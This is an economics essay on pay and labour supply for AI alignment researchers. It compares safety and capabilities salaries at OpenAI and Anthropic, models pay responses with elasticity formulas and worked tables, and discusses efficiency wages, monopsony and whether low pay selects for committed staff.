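Stipends would be more informative if we could compare students within one department. Stanford sets no maximum, and MIT has a high range that reaches $60,678, so both can pay above the minimum. If a department regularly did so to attract machine learning students but not alignment students, that would suggest good alignment students were easier to find. However, the published scales don't show who receives the extra money.

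### Safety and capabilities pay for the same person

The most direct way to look for a surplus of safety researchers is to compare what one company would pay the same person to work on safety and on capabilities. The city, taxes, company shares and the person's experience would be the same for both jobs. If the company had far more suitable candidates for safety than for capabilities, it could offer less for safety and still fill the job.

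In 2023, Smith could not find separate salaries for alignment and capabilities work. He expected capabilities work to pay more and thought his whole argument might depend on this. Job adverts now allow a rough test of whether capabilities work pays more.

Taro's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL* lists a 2025 OpenAI salary of $310,000 to $460,000 for work on reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding good results. OpenAI offered the same salary for pretraining safety that year. The closest match in 2026 is between two OpenAI jobs on recursive self-improvement. *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* is for people who will automate AI research, and *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* is for people who will guard against the dangers. The safety job had the same salary range in May as the capabilities job had in August. By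 October, OpenAI was offering $380,000 to $500,000 for the safety job, the same range as in OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Codex*, a capabilities job advertised in December.

By contrast, Anthropic's advert for *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)* offered $500,000 to $850,000 in April. The bottom of that range equalled the top of the range for alignment. The two ranges had been much closer in January.

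| Company and date | Safety or alignment | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $310,000–$460,000 | $310,000–$460,000 |
| OpenAI, May to August 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, October to December 2026 | $380,000–$500,000 | $380,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | $315,000–$340,000 | $280,000–$425,000 |
| Anthropic, March to April 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | $500,000–$850,000 |

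OpenAI appears to use a few standard salary ranges, each covering both safety and capabilities jobs. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* job, a capabilities post, still offered $295,000 to $445,000 in late November, less than the safety job on recursive self-improvement. Its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* job offered $380,000 to $500,000 in September. The main exception is *Researcher, Training*, which pays up to $600,000 and is for people who have already contributed to major training runs. Few people outside the leading companies can have that experience, which may explain the higher maximum.

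OpenAI's advertised salary for the safety job rose between June and October by 29 per cent at the bottom of the range and 12 per cent at the top, which is hard to reconcile with a surplus of experienced safety researchers. However, the two adverts may not be for the same work. The later one mentions managing other staff and covers a wide range of safety problems, so OpenAI may have started looking for someone more senior. OpenAI had also been offering the higher range for a capabilities job since at least June.

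At Anthropic, the midpoint of the salary range for one reinforcement learning post was 8 per cent above the midpoint for alignment in January and 59 per cent above it by spring. The company may only have moved that post into an existing, more senior range, rather than given its reinforcement learning staff a large raise. In January, it already had another reinforcement learning post at $500,000 to $850,000, when the first was at $280,000 to $425,000.

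The reinforcement learning post also calls for industry experience in machine learning research, whereas the alignment post calls for significant engineering experience but only some experience contributing to AI research projects. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* post offers $350,000 to $850,000, which is the same minimum as the alignment post but a maximum $350,000 higher. Pay on the pretraining and alignment teams might therefore differ only for senior engineers.

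Anthropic pays its safety and reinforcement learning fellows the same rate, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. That tells us little about the supply of either kind of researcher, because Anthropic chose a single rate for the whole programme.

The best evidence would be two offers from one company to the same person, one for safety work and one for other work, including the value of any shares. Some people will accept less to work for a cause they believe in, so a lower offer for safety wouldn't prove that there was a surplus of researchers. Equal offers wouldn't rule out a surplus either, because a company with a single pay scale may respond by rejecting more applicants instead of lowering pay.

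OpenAI's job adverts suggest that safety and capabilities work draw on the same people. The agent safety post is open to candidates with no background in safety or alignment, provided they are strong engineers or researchers who understand frontier models. Those candidates could also apply for capabilities jobs, so OpenAI can't pay them much less for safety work unless they care enough about it to accept lower pay. Newcomers who need a supervisor don't have that option, even if both groups would call themselves alignment researchers.

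## Calculating how pay would respond

In the bakery example, 15 per cent more bakers cut pay by 10 per cent. Two equations do the same calculation for any labour market, provided we know or are willing to guess the two elasticities:

demand: L = A·w^(−η)

supply: L = B·w^ε

L is the number of researchers and w is their yearly pay. The elasticity of labour demand is η (eta), and the elasticity of labour supply is ε (epsilon). A is the strength of demand, which rises, for example, when funders give employers more money. B is the size of the supply, which rises when more people become qualified.

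Suppose A grows by a per cent and B by b per cent. For small changes, the number of researchers that employers want grows by a minus η times the percentage change in pay. The number willing to work grows by b plus ε times the percentage change in pay. Pay settles where the two numbers are equal, so

percentage change in pay ≈ (a − b) / (η + ε).

Putting this into the supply equation gives

percentage change in employment ≈ (εa + ηb) / (η + ε).

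For the bakers, a is 0, b is 15, η is 0.5 and ε is 1. Pay falls by 15/1.5, or 10 per cent, and employment rises by 7.5/1.5, or 5 per cent.

The total pay of all researchers changes by roughly the sum of the two percentages. If only supply grows, total pay falls when η is below 1, stays the same when η is 1 and rises when η is above 1.

Pay depends on the difference between a and b. If demand and supply both grow by 20 per cent, pay doesn't change and employment grows by 20 per cent. An influx of new researchers therefore needn't lower pay if funding grows just as fast.

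The value of b should be the growth in qualified people, not in applications.

For large changes the short formulas are too rough. The exact version, with a and b as decimals, is

new pay / old pay = ((1 + a) / (1 + b))^(1/(η + ε)).

With 20 per cent more researchers and both elasticities at 1, the short formula gives a 10 per cent fall in pay and the exact formula gives 8.7 per cent. The tables below use the exact formula.

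All of this assumes that pay moves until everyone who wants a job at the going rate has one. It also assumes that researchers within a group are interchangeable, that newcomers want the same pay as existing researchers, and that the elasticities stay constant. It assumes too that newcomers don't create demand themselves, which would be wrong if many founded organisations and raised money for them.

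There seem to be no published estimates of either elasticity for alignment researchers, so the values have to be inferred from how employers are funded and what other work researchers could do.

### How strongly employers respond to pay

The simplest employer to model is a nonprofit that spends a fixed grant entirely on pay. A $3 million grant covers 20 people at $150,000 or 15 people at $200,000. In general, a grant of M dollars covers L = M/w posts at a salary of w, so a 1 per cent rise in pay means 1 per cent fewer posts, and η is 1.

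Most research posts have other costs too. If each researcher also needs c dollars for computing, an office and management, the grant covers M/(w + c) posts. A 1 per cent rise in pay then raises the cost of a post by less than 1 per cent, and

η = w / (w + c).

The nonprofit post in the funding example cost $250,000 in pay and $250,000 in other expenses, so η is 0.5. Cutting pay by 10 per cent would lower the cost of a post by 5 per cent and fund about 5 per cent more posts. If the $50,000 of taxes and benefits rises and falls with pay, η is 0.6. Funding a British doctoral student on the UKRI stipend involves few costs besides the stipend and the university fee, so η is about 0.8. An Anthropic fellow gets almost as much in computing as in pay, so a fixed budget for such fellowships would have an η of about 0.5.

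In the supervision model, the field has 300 junior posts whether juniors earn $150,000 or $100,000, so η is close to 0.

Frontier labs have no fixed grant, and they can change how much research they do and how they do it. Angrist (2024), in *Labor Demand*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a formula for a competitive industry that can expand or shrink freely:

η = (1 − s)σ + sδ.

Here s is labour's share of total costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily employers can replace workers with other inputs, and δ (delta) is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the product's price rises by 1 per cent. The first part of the formula covers employers who switch to other inputs when wages rise. The second covers sales lost because higher wages make the product more expensive. The grant formula is a special case, in which each researcher needs a fixed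 amount of other inputs (σ = 0) and the funder's total spending never changes (δ = 1).

The Hicks–Marshall rules describe what makes demand for labour more elastic, meaning that employers respond more strongly to changes in pay. UC Davis' *Hicks Marshall Laws of Derived Demand* lists four conditions: customers are sensitive to price, other inputs can easily replace labour, those inputs are easy to get more of, and labour is a large share of costs.

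Ease of replacement matters most here and is the hardest to measure. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated how easily four AI companies could swap staff for computing power in research. It used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how research computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The estimated σ was 2.58, which means staff and computing power are easy to swap.

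They then allowed for experiments needing more computing power as models grow, and the estimate fell to −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that extra staff are no use without extra experiments. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu couldn't separate researchers from other employees, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive.

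This rule points to a high η if σ really is 2.58, and a low η if σ is zero. But Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, found an error in Hicks's original derivation and showed that Marshall's first rule, usually the one about substitution, doesn't always hold once the error is corrected.

The supply of other inputs points to a low η, at least for a year or two. Anthropic says in its securities filing that its customers want more computing than it has. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and usually pays more for computing it needs at short notice. A lab that wanted to replace expensive researchers with computing would have to wait or pay extra.

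Customers' sensitivity to price has a moderate effect on how pay responds. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 1 per cent rise in the price of language models cuts their use by slightly more than 1 per cent in the short run. But labs don't sell alignment research separately, so alignment researchers' pay depends only weakly on what customers buy.

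Labour is a small share of AI companies' costs. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) puts Anthropic's personnel costs at $4.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $1.7 billion in the third quarter, which leaves about $3.1 billion for the first half. That was about 18 per cent of the company's total costs in that half, which were about $17 billion, judging by the revenue and operating loss in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Epoch AI's comparable figures for two Chinese companies work out at 15 per cent for MiniMax and 23 per cent for Z.ai.

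Angrist notes that a small share means inelastic demand only when δ is larger than σ, though people often assume it always does. With s at 0.18 and δ at 1.1, η is about 2.3 if σ is 2.58 and 0.2 if σ is zero.

Those figures are for all staff. The 2025 headcount listed 40 safety people at Anthropic. If we guess that each costs $1 million, together they would make up about 0.1 per cent of the company's costs. A raise for them would hardly change the price of its products, so η would be almost equal to σ and would depend mainly on whether someone or something else could do their work. OpenAI is willing to hire general engineers for safety posts, which suggests that labs have substitutes for some safety researchers, though perhaps not for those who choose the research questions.

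For the field as a whole, η is the average across employers, weighted by how many people each employs. If η is 0 for the half of junior posts limited by supervision, 0.5 for the 30 per cent funded by grants that also cover other costs, and 2.3 for the 20 per cent at labs that can easily substitute, the average is about 0.6.

### What decides how many people stay

The elasticity of supply, ε, depends on how many people have a reservation wage close to current pay. Suppose 1,000 people could do alignment research. Of these, 600 are committed to the cause and would work for $150,000 or less. The other 400 could earn good money elsewhere, and their reservation wages are spread evenly between $150,000 and $350,000. At $250,000, 800 people are willing to work. A 10 per cent raise would attract another 50, or about 6 per cent, so ε is about 0.6.

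If only 200 of the 1,000 were committed and the other 800 had outside options, 600 would be willing to work at $250,000. The same raise would attract another 100, and ε would be about 1.7. An influx of researchers therefore cuts pay more when a larger share of the field is committed, because fewer people leave when pay falls.

People with machine learning skills often have better-paid options. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States through employment records. Those who moved permanently from universities to industry eventually earned 63 per cent more than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. Moves to industry sped up after 2017, especially among the young. Yet 32 per cent of AI researchers still worked in academia in 2019, so a large pay gap doesn't draw everyone away.

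This fits a supply that responds to pay, but not without limit. We can't use it to estimate ε for alignment, because most of these researchers worked on other subjects and universities offer attractions such as tenure. Supply can also respond more over a longer period, since few people can become senior researchers within a year, whatever the pay, but many could over ten years.

Supply to one employer is much more elastic than supply to the field, because researchers can move between employers without leaving alignment. *Labor Market Power* (Berger, Herkenhoff and Mongey, 2022) studied local labour markets across the United States and put the underlying elasticity at about ten for small firms and lower for firms that dominate their market. At an elasticity of ten, a small firm that alone raised pay by 1 per cent would attract about 10 per cent more staff. Estimates vary with the method used.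 *Monopsony in Labor Markets* (Sokolova and Sorensen, 2021) compared 1,320 estimates from 53 studies and found that direct estimates were noticeably smaller than those calculated in reverse, from how pay changes with employment.

If every safety employer raised pay by 1 per cent, they couldn't all gain staff from each other, and with an ε of 0.5 the field would grow by only 0.5 per cent. With η also at 0.5, a 20 per cent influx would cut pay by 16.7 per cent, but someone who confused the two elasticities and set ε to ten would calculate a cut of only 1.7 per cent.

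The elasticity for one employer also helps explain why employers complain of shortages. Suppose a nonprofit has 35 staff on $400,000 each and faces a supply elasticity of 2. To attract one more person, it has to raise pay by about 1.4 per cent, or $5,700. If everyone gets the raise, the existing staff cost another $200,000, so the new hire adds about $600,000 to the payroll. Angrist points out that such an employer would always like to hire more people at the current wage. It will report a shortage even when it has chosen its pay carefully and could fill the posts by offering more.

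### If 20 per cent more juniors were qualified

Suppose the field employs 300 juniors at $150,000 each, for a total of $45 million. The number of qualified juniors then rises by 20 per cent, while demand for them stays the same.

| Type of employer | η | ε | New pay | Juniors employed | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision fixes the posts | 0 | 1 | $125,000 (−16.7%) | 300 (0%) | $37.5m (−16.7%) |
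| Grant with other costs, committed juniors | 0.5 | 0.5 | $125,000 (−16.7%) | 329 (+9.5%) | $41.1m (−8.7%) |
| Grant with other costs, juniors with good options | 0.5 | 2 | $139,000 (−7.0%) | 311 (+3.7%) | $43.4m (−3.6%) |
| Grant spent wholly on pay | 1 | 1 | $137,000 (−8.7%) | 329 (+9.5%) | $45.0m (0%) |
| Lab that can easily substitute | 2.3 | 1 | $142,000 (−5.4%) | 341 (+13.5%) | $48.4m (+7.4%) |
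| Mixture of employers | 0.6 | 1 | $134,000 (−10.8%) | 321 (+7.1%) | $43.0m (−4.5%) |

In the first row, 360 juniors would work at the old pay, but there are still only 300 posts. Pay falls until 60 of them choose other work. Those 60 are the people with the best alternatives, so they needn't be newcomers and may include some of the strongest researchers.

Employers are the same in the second and third rows, but juniors in the third can more easily find other work, so a smaller pay cut is enough to match the number of juniors to the number of jobs. However, most of the additional juniors leave alignment, or people already in the field leave instead.

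Total pay falls in both rows even though the grants haven't shrunk, because employers spend the difference on computing, offices and management for the additional staff. Dividing the old wage bill by the new number of researchers therefore underestimates the pay cut.

The pay cuts range from 5 to 17 per cent. This is much less than the earlier ratio of 25 applicants per vacancy might suggest, because unqualified applicants don't affect the calculation.

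### If the money for senior researchers doubled

Extra money has a different effect when an employer can't find people. Take 100 senior researchers who each earn $450,000 and need another $250,000 for computing and other costs. Together they cost $70 million a year. If grants for this work double to $140 million, the new level of pay has to satisfy

(w + $250,000) × L = $140 million,

where L is 100 × (w/$450,000)^ε.

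| ε for seniors | New pay | Seniors employed | Raises for the original 100 | Cost of new posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,150,000 (+156%) | 100 | $70.0m | $0 |
| 0.25 | $921,000 (+105%) | 120 | $47.1m | $22.9m |
| 1 | $679,000 (+51%) | 151 | $22.9m | $47.1m |
| 3 | $544,000 (+21%) | 176 | $9.4m | $60.6m |

If ε is 0.25, doubling the field's spending adds 20 researchers, and two-thirds of the new money goes into raises for people who already had jobs. If ε is 3, the same increase adds 76 researchers. ε might be that high if experienced people from other industries can move in and funders wait long enough for them.

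The 0.25 is a guess, but senior supply could well be that inelastic within a year. One source of senior people is the frontier labs, where recruiting is expensive. TechRadar puts Anthropic's personnel costs at about $322,000 per employee in one quarter, or about $1.3 million a year at that rate. Nearly two-thirds of that is shares, and the rest includes taxes and benefits as well as salary. The average covers every kind of job and reflects a very high share price, so it isn't a good guide to one researcher's pay. Still, an offer of $544,000 might not tempt many people who would have to give up valuable shares.

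The table's top row is unlikely. Most funders would rather leave money unspent than pay $1.15 million to someone who had been earning $450,000, and if nobody spends the money, pay doesn't rise.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that American government spending on research also significantly raised scientists' wages, because the number of scientists responded little to pay. Estimates that ignored the wage increase made research policy look 30 to 50 per cent more effective than it was. Firms without government money also had to pay the higher wages, which discouraged their own research. In alignment, a large grant to a few nonprofits could likewise make senior staff more expensive for universities and other nonprofits.

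Some of the raises may still be useful if they keep people in alignment who would otherwise leave. But doubling the money will not double the number of seniors employed unless ε is very large.

### Juniors and seniors in separate markets

The calculation so far has used a separate market for each group. But seniors supervise juniors and design the experiments that juniors run, so a change in the number of juniors affects the demand for seniors.

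Let σ now measure how easily employers can use juniors in place of seniors. When junior pay falls, employers have a reason to replace some seniors with juniors. They can also afford more research, for which they need more seniors. Angrist gives the net effect for any two inputs. Applied here, a 1 per cent fall in junior pay raises the demand for seniors by

(juniors' share of total pay) × (δ − σ) per cent.

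With a fixed budget, δ is 1. Lower pay for juniors then increases the demand for seniors if σ is below 1 and reduces it if σ is above 1.

Suppose the field has a fixed pay budget of $90 million. Half goes to 300 juniors at $150,000 each and half to 100 seniors at $450,000 each. The supply elasticity is 1 for juniors and 0.25 for seniors. As before, the number of qualified juniors rises by 20 per cent.

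| How easily juniors can replace seniors | Junior pay | Senior pay | Juniors employed | Seniors employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | −14.7% | +10.0% | +2.4% | +2.4% |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | −10.3% | +2.7% | +7.7% | +0.7% |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | −8.7% | 0% | +9.5% | 0% |
| Easily (σ = 2) | −7.5% | −2.2% | +11.0% | −0.6% |

The first row shows the supervision model with wages added. Junior pay falls to about $128,000. Employers spend the savings competing for seniors, whose pay rises to about $495,000, but the higher pay attracts only two or three more of them. The ratio of senior to junior pay rises from three to nearly four.

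More juniors can therefore create a surplus of juniors and make scarce seniors more expensive to hire. Average pay would not show this. In the first row, it falls by only about 2 per cent, although junior pay falls by 15 per cent and senior pay rises by 10 per cent.

Additional seniors have the opposite effect. If σ is 0 and the number of people qualified for senior posts rises by 10 per cent, senior pay falls by about 16 per cent, and junior pay and employment each rise by about 5 per cent. Training more supervisors would therefore raise junior pay but reduce what existing senior researchers earn.

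In time some of the juniors will become seniors, but the effect is slow. In the first row, only seven more juniors have jobs than before. If 10 per cent of juniors become senior each year, those seven will add less than one senior a year.

The right σ probably differs by task. A recent fellowship graduate might be able to take over a senior researcher's coding but not decide which experiments are worth running. Employers who reject capable newcomers because they lack supervisors are behaving as if σ is close to zero, at least over the year or so in which they make hiring decisions.

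### AI tools that do junior work

If AI tools take over work that juniors used to do, employers want fewer juniors at any given wage. In the formulas, A falls, so a is negative. Suppose each senior has enough work for two juniors instead of three, which cuts demand for juniors by a third. With η at 0.5 and ε at 1, junior pay and employment both fall by 24 per cent, to about $114,000 and 229 people.

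If the number of qualified juniors also rises by 20 per cent, junior pay falls by 32 per cent, to about $101,000, and 243 people have jobs. The rise in juniors alone would have cut pay by 11 per cent.

The effect on senior pay depends on how employers spend the savings. In the first case, total junior pay falls from $45 million to about $26 million. If employers spent all $19 million saved on seniors, whose supply elasticity is still 0.25, senior pay would rise by about 32 per cent and senior employment by 7 per cent. These figures are upper limits, because employers would spend some of the money on AI tools and the computing needed to run them.

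Senior researchers may also become more valuable because they do the work that AI can't. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of tasks that complement each other, with better technology shrinking the share that only people can do. If tasks complement each other, doing some much faster makes the rest the bottleneck, and people who can do the remaining tasks can ask for higher pay until AI can do them too.

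Anthropic shows that heavy use of AI tools doesn't have to reduce spending on staff. In September 2026 its models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to its code, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Yet in its most recent quarter the company spent about three and a half times as much on personnel as a year earlier. Much of that increase may come from hiring for a fast-growing business and from the value of its shares, and the total doesn't separate juniors from seniors. For a lab with fast-growing revenue, *a* can be positive even while AI takes over much of the coding. A nonprofit on a fixed grant doesn't have that growth to offset its reduced need for junior work.

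## How employers set pay when hundreds apply

The formulas for pay assume that salaries move freely, but most employers choose a salary, advertise it and pick from whoever applies. They may keep it the same when hundreds of people want the job or when they can't find anyone suitable.

### Why pay can stay put

Universities and government institutes often can't change pay quickly because they hire on scales set in advance for each grade. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that the US government was already struggling to recruit top researchers, and asked why an AI specialist who could expect tens of millions of dollars elsewhere would join it.

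Frontier labs can afford to raise their offers for particular people but may not want to. Anthropic assigns each new hire a level, which determines their pay, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that candidates cannot negotiate. In 2025 Anthropic also refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic staff, which news reports put at $100 million. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it unfair for one person to earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Meta happened to pick them (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*).

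The same idea of fairness makes it hard for employers to pay less when they have a surplus of applicants. If 300 people apply for one post, Anthropic could probably find someone who would take it for $50,000 less. But that person would work beside colleagues who earn more for the same job. To pay less without creating that gap, the company would have to cut pay for the whole level and risk losing current staff.

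An employer may also gain from paying more than it needs to fill its posts. Economists call this an efficiency wage. Higher pay can attract better people, keep them longer or encourage them to work harder. Holzer, Katz and Krueger (1991), in *Job Queues and Wages*, give a simple version based on resignations. If w is pay, T is the cost of replacing someone and Q(w) is the share of staff who leave each year, each worker costs

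w + T·Q(w).

The employer should raise pay until an extra dollar of pay saves only a dollar in replacement costs. Suppose a nonprofit has 20 researchers, and replacing one costs $200,000, mostly in senior people's time. Cutting everyone's pay by $10,000 saves $200,000 a year. But if the cut makes one more researcher leave each year, the cost of replacing them cancels the saving, however many people are waiting to apply.

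Holzer and his co-authors used a 1982 telephone survey of American employers to look for evidence that good pay creates lasting queues of applicants. Jobs that paid the minimum wage attracted more applicants than jobs that paid slightly more or slightly less. Apparently, the law had pushed pay above the level those employers would have chosen, and they had not fully offset the gain by making the jobs worse in other ways. However, Holzer and his co-authors warn that unqualified applicants can also lengthen the queue for a well-paid job.

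Monopsony is a different reason for pay not to move. In the strict sense it means a single buyer of labour, but economists also use the word when an employer has enough power over pay that it must offer more to attract more staff. That is why one more researcher on about $400,000 added about $600,000 to a nonprofit's payroll in the earlier example. With a supply elasticity of ε, the full cost of one more person is w(1 + 1/ε). A profit-making employer stops hiring when that equals what the person adds, so

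pay = (value of the last person hired) × ε / (1 + ε).

An employer facing an elasticity of 10 pays about 91 per cent of what the last person hired is worth to it, while one facing an elasticity of 2 pays about 67 per cent.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, measured this elasticity in an experiment. Mexico's government was hiring community development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. It advertised the jobs at 106 recruitment sites, randomly assigning each site a wage of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month. The higher wage brought 26 per cent more applications and raised the rate at which selected candidates filled vacancies by 35 per cent. Together these results imply an elasticity of a little over 2. Alignment researchers may respond quite differently, but the experiment shows that even a national government can have considerable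 power over pay.

Monopsony can explain why METR leaves posts unfilled, but not a lasting queue of capable juniors. In the textbook model, the employer hires every qualified person who will work at the wage it has chosen, and it would cut pay if suitable people were still waiting. A fixed pay scale or a lack of supervisors could explain the queue.

| Explanation | What we would observe | What would count against it |
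|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay scale | Pay changes on set dates for everyone at a grade | Offers change soon after applications rise or fall |
| Fairness among staff | Colleagues with the same job earn similar amounts, and the employer rarely matches rival offers | Large pay gaps between people doing the same work |
| Efficiency wage | Staff earn more than they could elsewhere and seldom resign, while qualified people wait for posts | Many resignations despite good pay |
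| Monopsony | Posts stay open at the advertised pay, and pay rises when a competitor arrives | Qualified people wait for posts, or a new competitor has no effect |

Real evidence often fits several of these rows. Anthropic kept 80 per cent of the people it hired over two years, according to Burleigh, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Good pay could explain Anthropic's figure, but so could its staff's belief in the mission. Most of the hires covered by Meta's figure probably came before its huge offers, so the figure doesn't show that such offers fail to keep people.

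An employer that keeps pay fixed can still benefit from a surplus of applicants by raising its requirements. Suppose a nonprofit pays $150,000 and used to hire people who could earn $140,000 elsewhere. With more applicants, it can hire people who could earn $170,000 elsewhere. The nonprofit now pays less for a given level of skill, but a salary survey would still show $150,000 for the same job title. To detect the change, we would need to compare the experience and test scores of the people hired each year.

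The surplus also leads some applicants to spend money to compete. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reports that some candidates for Anthropic spend thousands of dollars on private coaching and practice interviews. The founder of one coaching company argued that this makes sense if it raises a salary by $200,000. Competing also takes time, as when someone spends 60 hours on fellowship applications.

### What a pay cut would do to the queue

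A friend suggested to a former research analyst at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that effective altruist organisations should deal with their queues of applicants by paying less. The analyst doubted that this would work because the jobs also give people things that money can't easily buy: social status within the movement, a sense of purpose, the feeling of doing as much good as possible, and membership of a group they admire. Even an entry-level job at GiveWell had changed how people at parties treated the analyst. Employers would find it hard to remove these benefits, and mostly wouldn't want to.

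In Holzer and colleagues' model, people spread their applications until the chance of getting a job multiplied by its total value is the same for every job. Suppose an ordinary job pays $100,000 and attracts 20 applicants. A job with the same pay, plus status and purpose that applicants value at another $100,000, would attract 40. A $15,000 pay cut would reduce the number of applicants for the ordinary job by 15 per cent, to 17, but for the other job by only 7.5 per cent, to 37.

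The analyst guessed that if Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, cut its starting salary by $10,000 to $15,000, its applicants would fall from 800 to between 500 and 600. Another commenter took this to mean an elasticity of 1 to 2, reasoning that a 10 per cent cut would lose about 20 per cent of applicants. He noted that estimates for other workers are generally below 1, so if the guess is right, these applicants are unusually sensitive to pay.

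Calculating the elasticity requires the starting salary, which neither of them gave. If a $10,000 cut loses 200 applicants and a $15,000 cut loses 300, the elasticity is the starting salary divided by $40,000. That is 1 for a salary of $40,000, 2 for $80,000, and 2.5 for $100,000.

Even an elasticity of 2 would leave many applicants. To get from 800 applicants to 10, the funder would have to cut pay by a factor of about nine, for example from $90,000 to $10,000. In practice, many people would drop out once they could no longer live on the salary, but some would stay. One organisation got ten applications for a full-time job that paid only room and board.

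These numbers shouldn't go into the formulas for the whole field. They come from an analyst's offhand guess about applications to one funder, whose applicants could look for jobs elsewhere in the field. The guess also counts everyone who applies, whether or not they could do the work. Suppose only 40 of the 800 could do it well, and 20 of those have good offers from other employers. If a pay cut drives away those 20 and 230 others, the number of applicants falls by 31 per cent but the number of suitable ones halves. Someone at 80,000 Hours objected to pay cuts for a similar reason, fearing that they would put off the most experienced candidates.

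### How much scientists give up for work they value

Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) is the best-known attempt to measure how much pay researchers will give up for the kind of work they want. Stern studied firms that let their scientists take part in open science, including by publishing results. These firms may hire better researchers, so a simple comparison of salaries could show them paying more even if scientists accept less money in exchange for the freedom to publish.

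Stern avoided this problem by collecting the job offers that postdoctoral biologists received before they accepted one, and comparing offers made to the same person. Suppose a brilliant biologist has an offer of $120,000 from a firm that allows publishing and $130,000 from one that forbids it. A weaker biologist has two offers of $90,000, both from firms that forbid it. The offers that allow publishing are higher on average, at $120,000 compared with about $103,000, but the brilliant biologist, who is the only one with a choice, would have to give up $10,000 to publish.

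When Stern compared real job offers made to the same person, the more scientific jobs paid less, even when he left out academic jobs. The pattern did not appear when he didn't compare offers within each person, which is a good reason to distrust claims about commitment that rely on average salaries.

Later research found that scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. People also sort themselves between employers according to what they value. *A taste for science* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that doctoral students who preferred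 industry cared more about salary and less about science than those who preferred academia.

Researchers differ in how much pay they would give up to work on safety rather than capabilities, so the discount an employer can get depends on the least willing person it needs to hire. Suppose 100 equally good researchers would give up amounts spread evenly from nothing to $100,000 a year. A lab that needs 20 of them could pay $80,000 less for safety work and still fill its posts, while a lab that needs 80 could pay only $20,000 less. Growing demand for safety staff would therefore shrink the discount even if nobody became less committed.

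In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest pay they would accept in industrial jobs with different rules on publishing. More able scientists wanted more money to give up publishing because they valued it more. But the 2014 survey found that scientists who thought themselves highly able also wanted higher pay than others in jobs that let them publish. A very able alignment researcher may likewise accept a large pay cut to do safety work and still earn more than the rest of the team.

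The pay that scientists give up for freedom to publish is only a rough guide to what people would give up for a chance to prevent harm. Publications can lead to better jobs, so some of that lost pay is an investment in the scientists' own careers. The surveys also record what people said they would accept, whereas Stern used real offers. We can't work out from these studies how much pay alignment researchers would give up, but the results make it unlikely that one figure would fit everybody.

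### Does low pay select for commitment?

If some people will accept much less for work they believe in, a mission-driven organisation could use low pay to find them. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that high salaries would attract people who care less about doing good. In a small organisation, almost everyone makes judgement calls about what to work on or whom to hire, so a few such people could gradually change its direction. The writer had seen two people with different values seriously disrupt the work of ten.

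He didn't want poverty wages, but he was worried about nonprofits regularly paying more than $150,000. He suggested paying about 80 per cent of the market rate, with a lower percentage for higher earners. Someone who could earn $200,000 elsewhere might get 60 per cent of that, or $120,000.

A participant in a separate discussion of alignment applied similar reasoning to researchers, arguing that those who were mainly there for the money would leave at a salary of $100,000 but stay undetected at $250,000. This argument is more persuasive for alignment than for most jobs if Wentworth is right that the field lacks a good way to check its research, because an employer that can't judge the results has more reason to care about motives.

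But low pay also excludes committed people who need the money. One critic knew people in the movement who supported children, ageing parents, or a spouse who was disabled or whose visa did not allow them to work. The writer agreed that such people should get more, but another commenter pointed out that American employers generally can't lawfully base pay on family circumstances.

Experienced candidates can usually earn more elsewhere than recent graduates can. They are also more likely to have mortgages and dependants, and may get less out of belonging to an admired group. Low pay therefore selects for youth as well as commitment, and the alignment field already has plenty of young applicants.

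Another critic doubted that accepting less money shows the right kind of commitment. Research on the general public had found a correlation of only about 0.24 between willingness to give up resources for others and concern for the most effective ways of helping, so someone could accept a low salary and still choose useless projects. A third participant replied that 0.24 is a decent correlation in personality research, and that the researchers had not designed their measures to answer this question.

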